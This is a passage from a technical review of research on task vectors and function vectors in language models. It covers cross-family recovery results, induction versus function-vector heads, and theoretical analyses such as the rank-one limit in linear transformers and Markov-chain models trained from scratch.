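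The result of an intervention also depends on the prompt that receives it. A zero-shot prompt has no examples that conflict with an inserted vector, whereas Cheng and Zhang had to replace nearly every example answer before the model stopped performing the task in the receiving prompt. Their experiment would make a task look distributed across positions even if one position held all the information needed to perform it.

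Li and colleagues' finding that transferable representations are sparse therefore applies specifically to unoptimised activations inserted at one position of a zero-shot prompt, on tasks with short answers. It fits capitalisation and most translation well. To reverse a list, the model also has to process the query's words differently, and in arithmetic problems the examples continue to influence the solution as the model writes it. With invented labels, the rule itself is spread over the examples, and the model may have to look it up again for each query.

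## Results across model sizes and families

Most of the experiments described so far used only a few models, so vectors that work in Llama or Qwen might fail in other models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors on 36 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and task vectors on 29 of them. They could not test task vectors on the other seven, which belong to the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families, because of software changes.

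The eleven tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capital cities, and translation in both directions between English and each of French, German, Italian and Spanish. Da Silva and colleagues inserted the vectors into zero-shot prompts and calculated a recovery ratio, which is the restored accuracy divided by the same model's accuracy with five examples.

The experiments covered every layer for both kinds of vector. For function vectors, they also covered eight head counts from 2 to 1,024 and eight strengths from 0.5 to 64. A "default" version stayed closer to the original method, with a strength of 1 and only two head counts (2 and 16, or 2 and 64 in models above 14 billion parameters).

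Peak recovery is the ratio at the best combination of layer, heads and strength. Average recovery is the mean ratio over all layers, still using the best heads and strength. The table gives the percentage of model–task pairs whose peak recovery passed each threshold.

| Threshold (share of five-example accuracy) | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
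| Function vector, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even after the full search, function vectors failed to restore half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the pairs. Translation out of English often failed. Task vectors seemed steadier in large models, and Da Silva and colleagues report that these vectors worked decently in all seven models with 13 billion parameters or more. Results were uneven among smaller models, with GPT-J 6B recovering well on all the tasks and Qwen2 7B failing on many.

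### How the search affects the scores

For a model with 32 layers and at least 1,024 heads, the full search covers 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 settings per task. Peak recovery is the highest score among them, measured on the same queries used to choose the setting. Suppose twenty settings all have a true accuracy of 40%. With 50 word pairs, the number used for function vectors, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about seven points. If the errors were independent, the best of the twenty settings would score about 53% on average. The actual overestimate should be smaller because all settings are tested on the same 50 pairs, which makes their errors correlated.

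The recovery ratio also counts the model's unaided accuracy as an effect of the vector. This is more likely to matter because the search includes weak vectors and late layers, where an added vector may barely change the output.

Both effects make the failures more convincing than the successes. A pair that stays below 50% does so even with the most favourable setting and with any unaided accuracy counted in its score. A success shows that a working setting exists, but a developer would still need correct answers to find it.

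Average recovery, by contrast, can understate how well a task vector works. A vector that restores 90% in ten of 32 layers and nothing in the rest has a peak of 90% but an average of only 28%. We would expect this pattern if the model forms the task representation in its middle layers. The low averages for task vectors therefore show that the choice of layer matters, not that the vectors work poorly.

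### Comparisons between families

Nobody has established why the vectors fail in some families. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes, context lengths and other features, and found no clear pattern. They suspect differences in training data, but could not test this. GPT-J was trained on 402 billion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, but the families also differ in many other ways.

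The number of heads that carry the task may explain some of the failures. For capital cities, a function vector built from two of GPT-J's 448 heads worked almost as well as any. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had little effect with fewer than 128 of 1,024 heads, and adding heads kept improving it up to 512. A researcher who summed only the top ten heads would conclude that Mistral has no usable representation of the task. The important heads also vary more between tasks in Llama-3.1-8B than in GPT-J, so Todd and colleagues' single ranking of heads for all tasks suits GPT-J better.

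Normalisation is another possible explanation, mainly for Gemma, where it may leave function vectors too weak to have much effect. Da Silva and colleagues found that function vectors worked unevenly in Gemma 2, and especially poorly in the 27B model. They tried strengths up to 64, so weakness alone is a less likely explanation there.

Function vectors worked better on average in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions, whereas task vectors usually worked equally well or worse. How easy a model family seems to steer can therefore depend on the method and on whether researchers test the base or instruction-tuned version.

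Models of similar size still differ. Nadaf compared models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that adding a vector made base Gemma name a thing's category with 90.2% accuracy, against 8.5% for base Llama. Capitalisation worked in 41 to 87% of cases in Llama and Gemma but in less than 9% in Mistral. Tokenisation could contribute to the difference in capitalisation, since each family may split a capitalised word into different tokens. How well a model can already do the task may also matter, since within each model steering worked better on tasks with higher zero-shot accuracy (correlations of 0.72 to 0.87).

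Some findings hold across very different models. Han and colleagues found the correlation between task decodability and accuracy even in Mamba 8B, a recurrent model rather than a transformer. In the larger Llama and all the Gemma-2 models, the most clearly decodable logical operators were AND, NAND, OR and NOR. These are the four whose answers contain unequal shares of 0s and 1s, so the simpler explanation of their decodability applies to these models too.

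### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Da Silva and colleagues tested whether a vector is enough to make a model perform a task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, asked which attention heads a model needs when the examples are in the prompt, and whether those heads differ with model size.

They compared two kinds of head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. To score a head, they fed the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how much attention the head paid to the token it ought to copy:

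induction score = Σ attention from the repeat of token i to token i + 1 of the first copy ÷ total attention

To find function-vector heads, they used the indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had done.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by function-vector score with the top 2% by induction score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores are related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

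This correlation can confound an ablation experiment. A researcher who removes the 100 strongest induction heads will probably remove some function-vector heads too, and may attribute the drop in performance to the wrong kind of head. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

Yin and Steinhardt tested seven sizes of Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters), four of GPT-2 (117 million to 1.6 billion) and Llama 2 7B. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of the attention heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. They had identified the function-vector heads on 26 other tasks, so they did not choose these heads for their effect on the test tasks.

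Without exclusion, removing either kind of head reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads reduced it most. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The gap between the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

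#### Why size complicates the comparison

The smallest model has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. The largest models have 1,024, so exclusion spares about twenty. Using the same percentage therefore amounts to a different experiment at each end of the size range. Small models may also have had less accuracy to lose, if they were worse at the tasks to begin with.

Although function-vector heads become more important as models grow, their individual scores showed no clear trend with size. Scores were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, and low in both Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B. Adding a function vector to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model's heads are too narrow, since each outputs 80 numbers, compared with 128 in some similar models. However, Llama 2 7B's heads also output 128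 numbers, and their scores were low.

The result also depends on what counts as in-context learning. Earlier research often measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with size. The induction score also detects only literal repetition. The heads that look up labels in Gao and Gao's circuit work much like induction heads, but they match the class of a sentence rather than a repeated token, so they could score poorly on random sequences.

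Intermediate versions of Pythia show that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which later fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads during training could test this.

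### Comparisons within one family

Models from one family usually share a tokeniser and most of their architecture, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to size. But it can still have other causes, such as the amount of training text. Gemma 2 2B was trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 9B model on 8 trillion, according to Da Silva and colleagues.

Li and colleagues found a contrast between widespread task identity and sparse transfer at all three sizes of Gemma 3 and all three of Qwen3. The two counting tasks transferred badly at every size, and the experiments at the commas of mixed tasks showed no steady trend with size. Size therefore doesn't seem to change the contrast much in the range from 4 to 27 billion parameters. Small changes would be hard to detect, partly because the layer search was coarser in the 27B model.

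Gao and Gao found the same parts of their label-lookup circuit in models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters in one family, but the models differed in how they handled reversed labels, such as "negative" for a compliment. Larger models are generally better at following such examples despite the words' usual meaning. The heads that work against the most recent label also counteract the label words' usual meaning, and their influence grew along with this ability.

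In a small replication with ten prompts per model, Cheng and Zhang found 60% transfer between rival tasks in Llama-3.2-1B and 90% in the 3B model, a difference of three prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B also reached 90%, while the larger Gemma-2-2B reached only 40%, so size does not predict the result across families.

The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison between models. On GSM8K, the task operators of Xiong and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 11.7 points, closing 79% of the gap. They raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 19.8 points but closed only 62% of its 32.0-point gap, because the larger model started from a lower zero-shot accuracy.

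The best layer may also change with model size. *Context Is King* (2026) studied prompts that impose a new order on a familiar sequence, and patched in the activation of one item to see which item the model would name next. In Gemma-31B, the answer always followed the order given in the prompt. The depth at which the patch took effect rose from 46% of the network in smaller models to 70% in larger ones. This is a reason to repeat the layer search for each model size, although the experiment did not measure task transfer, since it patched in an item and left the rule in the prompt.

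### The main studies side by side

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) used the smallest model, a three-layer transformer trained from scratch. The model predicts numbers, so its score is an error rather than an accuracy. The table lists it alongside the studies of larger models. "B" stands for billion parameters, and the last column shows which results can be compared.

| Study | Models | Quantity measured | Result | Comparable with |
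|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendel and colleagues | 3 families, 2.8–30B | Recovery ratio, task vectors | About 80–90% on average | Other recovery ratios, roughly |
| Todd and colleagues | 3 families, 6–70B | Recovery ratio, function vectors | 57–84% on six tasks | Other recovery ratios, roughly |
| Da Silva and colleagues | 14 families, 1.5–72B | Recovery ratio at the best setting | At least half in 69% (task vectors) or 76% (function vectors) of pairs | Other recovery ratios, roughly |
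| Li and colleagues | Gemma 3 and Qwen3, 4–27B | Recovery ratio, task vectors | Over half on 12 (Gemma 3) or 10 (Qwen3) of 14 tasks, in at least one size | Other recovery ratios, roughly |
| Li and colleagues | The same | Probe accuracy | Nearly 100% in middle and late layers | No other row |
| Han and colleagues | Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, 2–70B | Nearest-neighbour decoding | 43% and 68% for two task families in the 8B model | No other row |
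| Nadaf | 3 families, 7–9B | Restored accuracy, added vectors | From 3% (reversing a word) to 100% (plurals) | No other row |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen3 and Llama, 3–8B | Share of gap closed on GSM8K | 79% in Qwen3-4B, 62% in Qwen3-8B | No other row |
| Cheng and Zhang | 3 families, 1–3B | Transfer between rival tasks | 40–90% by model in the replication; 16.7% over all pairs in one model | No other row |
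| Gao and Gao | 3 families, 0.6–8B | Change in log-probability margin when labels are exchanged | −4.9 to −7.2 in three models of 3–4B | No other row |
| Yin and Steinhardt | 3 families, 0.07–7B | Accuracy lost without certain heads | Similar for both kinds of head at 0.07B; gap widens with size | No other row |
| *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* | One 3-layer model | Mean squared error | About 0.25, against 1.2 for random predictions | No other row |

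Even the recovery ratios are only roughly comparable. Todd et al. counted only queries that the model had answered correctly with examples, and Li et al. required the whole answer to match. Hendel et al. and Li et al. chose the layer using separate queries, but Da Silva et al. did not.

Figures from different measures cannot be ranked against each other. A probe accuracy of 100% and a recovery ratio of 60% do not mean that a model represents 40% less of the task in transferable form. Similarly, 16.7% transfer between rival tasks is consistent with a recovery ratio of 80%, because only transfer between rival tasks requires overriding another task.

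### The largest models tested

| Measurement | Largest model | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes for task identity | Gemma 3 27B | Li and colleagues |
| Nearest-neighbour decoding of the task | Llama-3.1-70B | Han and colleagues |
| Task vectors and function vectors at the pre-answer token | Qwen2-72B | Da Silva and colleagues |
| Transplants from other format tokens | Gemma 3 27B | Li and colleagues |
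| Removing function-vector and induction heads | Llama 2 7B | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Share of gap closed by task operators | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Xiong and colleagues |
| Swapping all example answers between rival tasks | Llama-3.2-3B | Cheng and Zhang |

Testing whether a task can be decoded from many tokens but transferred from only a few requires probing and transplanting activations from several tokens in the same model. Gemma 3 27B is the largest model with both measurements. The studies of models with about 70 billion parameters measured decoding or transfer at the token before the answer, where both usually succeed, so they cannot show whether transfer is still limited to a few tokens at that size.

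All the large models in these studies have public weights, and those with 70 billion parameters or more date from 2023 and 2024. Only the developers of closed frontier models could run such experiments on them. But outside researchers could repeat the experiments of Li and colleagues on Llama-3.1-70B, which would more than double the largest size at which these studies have tested the contrast.

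## Theory and small models trained from scratch

Experiments on pretrained models can show that a task vector works, but they reveal little about why training produces one. To study that question, researchers have analysed simplified transformers mathematically and trained small ones on artificial data, which lets them control the number of tasks and the layout of the prompts.

### Why one vector might be enough

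An attention head outputs a weighted sum of the vectors it copies, so the last colon receives the information from ten examples already combined. This loses information, but the loss matters little if a few numbers are enough to specify the task.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, describe a family of tasks for which this is true. Each task multiplies an input by a long list of weights w, but the lists for different tasks are related:

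w = Uβ

The matrix U is the same for every task, and β is a short list of numbers. If w has a thousand entries and β has five, the examples need to determine only five numbers.

Tang and colleagues looked for something similar in Llama-3-8B, using prompts whose examples share a factual relation and corrupted prompts in which that relation is broken. They copied 68 to 73 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions from an intact prompt into a corrupted one. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all the other dimensions restored none. They do not conclude that the whole mechanism of in-context learning fits into so few dimensions.

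A compact vector is useful only if the rest of the model can act on it. Han and colleagues tracked a small transformer as it trained on synthetic tasks. They found that as the vectors for different tasks became easier to separate, the model also learned to apply a different procedure for each task.

### A task vector as a single example

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single example made by mixing the real ones. They derive this from linear transformers, which have no perceptrons and use attention scores directly as weights, without the exponential function of ordinary attention. These simplifications make it possible to write down the model's predictions.

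Suppose each example pairs an input vector xᵢ with an output vector yᵢ. Apart from some scaling, one layer of linear attention answers a query x with

ŷ = Wx, where W = (y₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ) ÷ n

Each term yxᵀ is a matrix whose columns are all multiples of y, so it has rank one if it is nonzero. A sum of several such matrices can have a higher rank, which lets it map different queries to vectors that point in different directions.

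With a task vector, the mixing comes first. The model combines the examples using weights βᵢ, and the result serves as the only example in the zero-shot prompt:

x̄ = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ

ȳ = β₁y₁ + … + βₙyₙ

W = ȳx̄ᵀ

This W has rank one however many examples went into it, so its answer to every query is a multiple of ȳ.

#### A mapping that one vector cannot express

Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A", and let the task be to switch a letter's case. The correct matrix is [0 1; 1 0], where the semicolon separates the rows.

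The correct matrix, up to the division by n, is the sum of [0 0; 1 0] from the pair "a → A" and [0 1; 0 0] from the pair "A → a". If the model mixes the two examples with weights of ½, then x̄ and ȳ are both (½, ½), and W is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]. The answer to both queries is then (¼, ¼), which favours neither letter. No other mixing weights give the correct matrix, because mixing produces a rank-one matrix, which cannot send the two letters in different directions as the correct matrix does.

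Dong and colleagues prove that a rank-one matrix can map x to y and y back to x only if y = x or y = −x. They therefore expect a task vector to fail on most tasks that require both mappings, except copying and perhaps antonyms.

### Two-way tasks in Llama

To test this, Dong and colleagues combined ordinary tasks with their reverses. In the two-way version of English-to-French translation, for example, the model has to translate words in both directions. The table gives accuracy for Llama-7B with ten examples.

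| Task | One way: few-shot | One way: task vector | Both ways: few-shot | Both ways: task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to capital letter | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | – | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

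On all eight two-way tasks built from a task and its reverse, the vector reached only 33 to 55% accuracy. With letters, it often led to the right letter in the wrong case. Some of these tasks are also much harder for the model even when the examples are in the prompt, so the vector accounts for only part of the drop. The case-changing task is the clearest evidence that the vector itself falls short, because few-shot accuracy there stayed at 100%.

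The model's internal activity also fits the proposal. Dong and colleagues measured how strongly each attention link affects the model's error. They found signs that the model first joins each input to its output and then combines the examples at the last arrow, just before the layer where task vectors work best. Later examples received more weight than earlier ones, as their theory predicts.

#### The problem with one-way tasks

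Taken literally, the rank-one limit rules out far more than two-way tasks. If every answer is a multiple of ȳ, at most two tokens can ever score highest, one for positive multiples and one for negative ones. A task vector therefore could not capitalise the whole alphabet, yet in Llama-7B it did so with 91% accuracy. Copying many different letters would also fail, because it requires a matrix of higher rank and the proof covers one pair of vectors at a time.

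The later layers of a real model must therefore do something that the linear model leaves out, such as retrieving stored information about the query. The two-way failures may also have a simpler explanation. A vector might convey only one rule, such as "capitalise", whereas a two-way task requires the model to choose between two rules after reading the query. Antonyms need only one rule because the same rule works in both directions. Testing a task such as naming the other half of a famous duo would help separate these explanations, since it also needs only one rule, but the two names are unlikely to have opposite vectors.

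Comparisons with real examples also complicate the idea that a task vector acts as a single example. In trained linear transformers, Dong and colleagues found that a task vector performed about as well as one example. In Llama-13B, a task vector with no examples in the prompt averaged 72.3%, close to the model's 72.9% with two examples. This doesn't contradict the proposal, because a mixture of ten examples could well be more informative than one ordinary example. But it means that the number of examples a vector matches is a poor test of the proposal.

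If one vector carries too little information, using several should help most on two-way tasks. With four examples in the prompt, replacing all five arrows instead of only the last raised accuracy on those tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%. That was the largest gain among the five kinds of task, but the standard deviation across repetitions was about one point.

### Adding a vector to the query

A fixed vector can produce many different answers if the model adds it to the query instead of using it as an example. Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, analyse this possibility for factual questions with one-token answers:

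answer ≈ query + task vector

Bu and colleagues found that in GPT2-medium, adding a vector for "capital" to the vector for a country gives approximately the vector for its capital city. For example, adding it to "France" would give roughly "Paris", and adding it to "Poland" would give roughly "Warsaw".

Adding a fixed vector v also fails on two-way tasks, which map x to y and y to x. If y = x + v and x = y + v, then v must be zero, so x and y must be the same. The failures in Llama are therefore as consistent with addition as with the rank-one limit. Addition has the advantage that it can work on one-way tasks, but it does not explain why the antonym vector worked.

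Bu and colleagues prove that their simplified transformer learns such task vectors when it is trained on questions and answers, where each question includes a token that names the task, such as "capital". When trained only on prompts made of word pairs, the model instead memorises features of individual words. Unlike the linear model, theirs includes ordinary attention weights and normalisation, but it has a single layer, and they assume that the data already have a convenient geometric structure.

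### Failures that the rank-one limit does not explain

In small pretrained models, extracted task vectors can fail even on one-way tasks. Jhingran (2026) tested nine of Dong and colleagues' tasks on GPT-2-large and GPT-2-XL in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, and the vectors never exceeded 10% accuracy. Jhingran attributes this to the rank-one limit. But an extracted vector reached 95% accuracy in Llama-7B on giving the "-ing" form of a verb, so the limit cannot fully explain the failures.

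Jhingran also trained one vector per task directly, adjusting it until it produced correct answers on training pairs. The table gives GPT-2-large's accuracy on new pairs. The last column is for a small trained network that uses the query's activation and a summary of the examples to compute a different vector to add for each query.

| Task | Ten examples | One trained vector | Query-dependent addition |
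|---|---|---|---|
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 82% | 57% | 83% |
| Past to present tense | 18% | 62% | 89% |
| Singular to plural | 67% | 45% | 41% |
| Antonyms | 70% | 42% | 30% |

A single vector can therefore convey much of a one-way task even where the extracted vector fails. The single vector beat the examples by 44 points on past tenses. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2026) likewise reports that trained vectors outperform extracted ones and work at arbitrary layers and positions, so some apparent limits of task vectors come from the extraction method.

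Antonyms are one of the few tasks that the rank-one limit permits in both directions. An extracted vector worked well on them in Llama-7B, but neither trained method came close to few-shot accuracy in GPT-2. Jhingran suggests that antonyms are arbitrary pairs with no rule to convey, but the Llama-7B result shows that a vector can at least trigger pairs that a model has already learned. Differences between the models and their training could explain why the results conflict.

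The limit doesn't explain the poor transfer of counting tasks in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 either. Counting the colours in a list is a one-way task with very few possible answers, so it should be easier to express with one vector than naming capitals. Li and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to counting's need for intermediate results at earlier tokens, which concerns computation rather than the rank of a mapping. The limit also doesn't explain why a vector covers only the first step of a mixed task, since the theory deals with a single output.

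### Regression models trained from scratch

The three-layer model in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* learned to solve linear regression problems. Six hidden weights define the task in each prompt, and each answer is the sum of six input numbers multiplied by those weights. The model is given up to 63 examples and has to predict the answer for a new input.

The researchers found a task vector at the answer tokens when each answer directly followed its input, but found none when an extra token, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, separated the two. They inserted the vector at a placeholder token before a new query, where the model could attend to it. The model's error was then far lower than that of random predictions but somewhat higher than with the examples in the prompt.

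This conflicts with the result from Dong and colleagues' linear transformers, in which vectors formed at the extra token. The linear transformers had positional encoding (information about each token's place in the prompt) and the regression model did not, which may explain the difference. The researchers themselves suggest that pretrained models use an arrow because they have learned its meaning, while in a model trained from scratch the arrow is only a spare position.

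Vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and on problems with four to seven weights. Deeper models seemed to spread the task over several layers. Within a prompt, the vector was clearest around the point where further examples stopped improving the predictions, and it became less distinct after that.

Neither pattern carries over well to pretrained models. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 have dozens of layers and still form strong task vectors, which kept improving as the number of examples increased to 32. Regression may differ because a deep network can calculate the answer directly from all the examples, without first summarising them.

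#### Training a model to form a task vector

The researchers then added a second objective to training:

total loss = error with the examples in the prompt + error on a new query with only the vector

The second term penalises the model if the activation at a chosen layer does not contain enough information to perform the task. Training applies this penalty after every example, so the model has to form a usable vector each time.

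Eight-layer models with ordinary training learned to use examples, but an extracted vector was almost useless. In-context learning therefore does not require a transferable vector at a single position. With the added objective, accuracy with the vector nearly matched accuracy with the examples, as long as the chosen layer was not too early. Ordinary performance stayed about the same.

Some models trained with the added objective also performed better on unfamiliar prompts. For example, they adapted better when the rule in a modular arithmetic task changed after several examples. The gain was slight for linear regression. The objective also improved task vectors in models trained on two kinds of artificial language, with sequences generated by either five hidden Markov models or 100 finite automata. These results show that a developer can build a task vector into a small model, but not that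 ordinary language training does the same.

### Recognising a Markov chain

Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer networks on sequences generated from K probability tables, and varied K. Each table describes a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A table for ten states has 10 × 10 entries.

The networks either recognised a memorised table or estimated the probabilities from the sequence itself. An induction head estimates them by counting what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. This method also works for tables the network has never encountered.

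| Number of chains in training | Method the network learns |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Recognising the chain |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting at first, then recognising the chain after long enough training |
| Above about 7,000 | Counting only |

The upper boundary is extrapolated, because networks near it would take too long to switch. A second method gave an estimate of about 5,000.

The lower boundary depends on which mechanism forms first. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, the boundary roughly doubled. When they gave the network the chain's identity, which speeds up memorisation, the boundary rose about tenfold. The upper boundary depends on how many tables the network can store and retrieve.

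#### What the vector contains

To recognise a chain, the first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second layer averages these vectors to produce the task vector. A final perceptron combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next state.

Averaging is a natural way to identify a chain. Suppose "3 then 7" has a probability of 0.4 in chain A and 0.1 in chain B. Each time a 3 leads to a 7, the odds in favour of A become four times as high. On a logarithmic scale, this means adding a fixed amount:

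evidence for chain k = Σ log(probability of each observed step in chain k)

The average of suitable pair vectors contains this sum, divided by the number of steps.

When Gibson and colleagues patched the task vector from a chain B sequence into a run on a chain A sequence, the network predicted the next state using B's table. This resembles the experiments in which a task vector overrode conflicting examples in LLaMA.

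They also trained linear decoders to recover from the vectors both the probability that the sequence came from each of the K chains and how often each state followed another. The results suggest that the vectors encode the chain probabilities, a form of task identity, and not the transition frequencies.

However, a task vector can also work for new chains. In a simplified network without an induction head, this happened when training included very many chains and the vector had at least about 100 dimensions, enough to hold a full table. The vector then provided the statistics themselves. So a successful transplant isn't enough to tell whether a model has recognised a familiar task or summarised a new one.

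### From small models to pretrained ones

Several findings in large models resemble the Markov-chain results. If a vector encodes the probability of each possible task, more examples should make vectors from different prompts more alike. Li and colleagues observed this in Gemma 3, though not in all the Qwen3 models. In Pythia, heads that carry task information appeared well after induction heads, as in the middle range of the table. Unlike the small networks, which replaced one method with the other, Pythia kept both kinds of head.

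The two methods may also apply to different kinds of prompt. A pretrained model could recognise an antonym task because its training text contained many antonyms, but if a prompt pairs compliments with "foo", the model has to look up the pairing in the prompt. Nobody can count the tasks in ordinary training text, so the boundaries at 94 and 7,000 chains have no direct equivalent there.

For linear attention, Dong and colleagues derive solutions at which the training loss is flat, given certain restrictions on the weights, but ordinary training may not reach them. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* reports that the layers of real transformers transform task vectors in a largely linear way, which gives some support to a linear approximation. However, even if the model transforms the vector linearly, its answer can depend on the query in a highly nonlinear way, as it must for one vector to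 produce the capitals of many countries.

Small models can show that a mechanism is possible, and controlled training can show what causes it to appear in those models. To establish that a pretrained model uses the same mechanism, researchers still have to test predictions that competing explanations do not make. The two-way tasks were a good start, but addition and a choice between two rules predict most of the same failures.

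### Why transferable states form late

Li and colleagues speculate that language models delay forming a task state to avoid wasting capacity. They suggest that the residual stream may be easier to learn from than attention, which would encourage a model to condense the task there, but only when it needs the result and only for the next step. They did not test this explanation.

The training objective is a simpler explanation. Predicting the colon after "A" doesn't require information about the task, so training may produce a usable state only at the colon, even if forming one earlier would have no downside.

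The architecture doesn't force a delay, since the regression models formed a task vector at each answer token, before the next query arrived, and retrieved it through attention. However, they had no separate token between the query and its answer where they could have formed it later. With the added objective, the eight-layer models formed a strong vector after every example without a noticeable loss in ordinary performance. This is weak evidence against the capacity explanation, because these models may have had capacity to spare.

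A direct way to test whether limited capacity or the training objective causes the delay is to train small transformers of different widths on prompts with several format tokens before each answer. Wider models should form transferable states at earlier tokens if capacity is the cause, but width should make little difference if the cause is the training objective.
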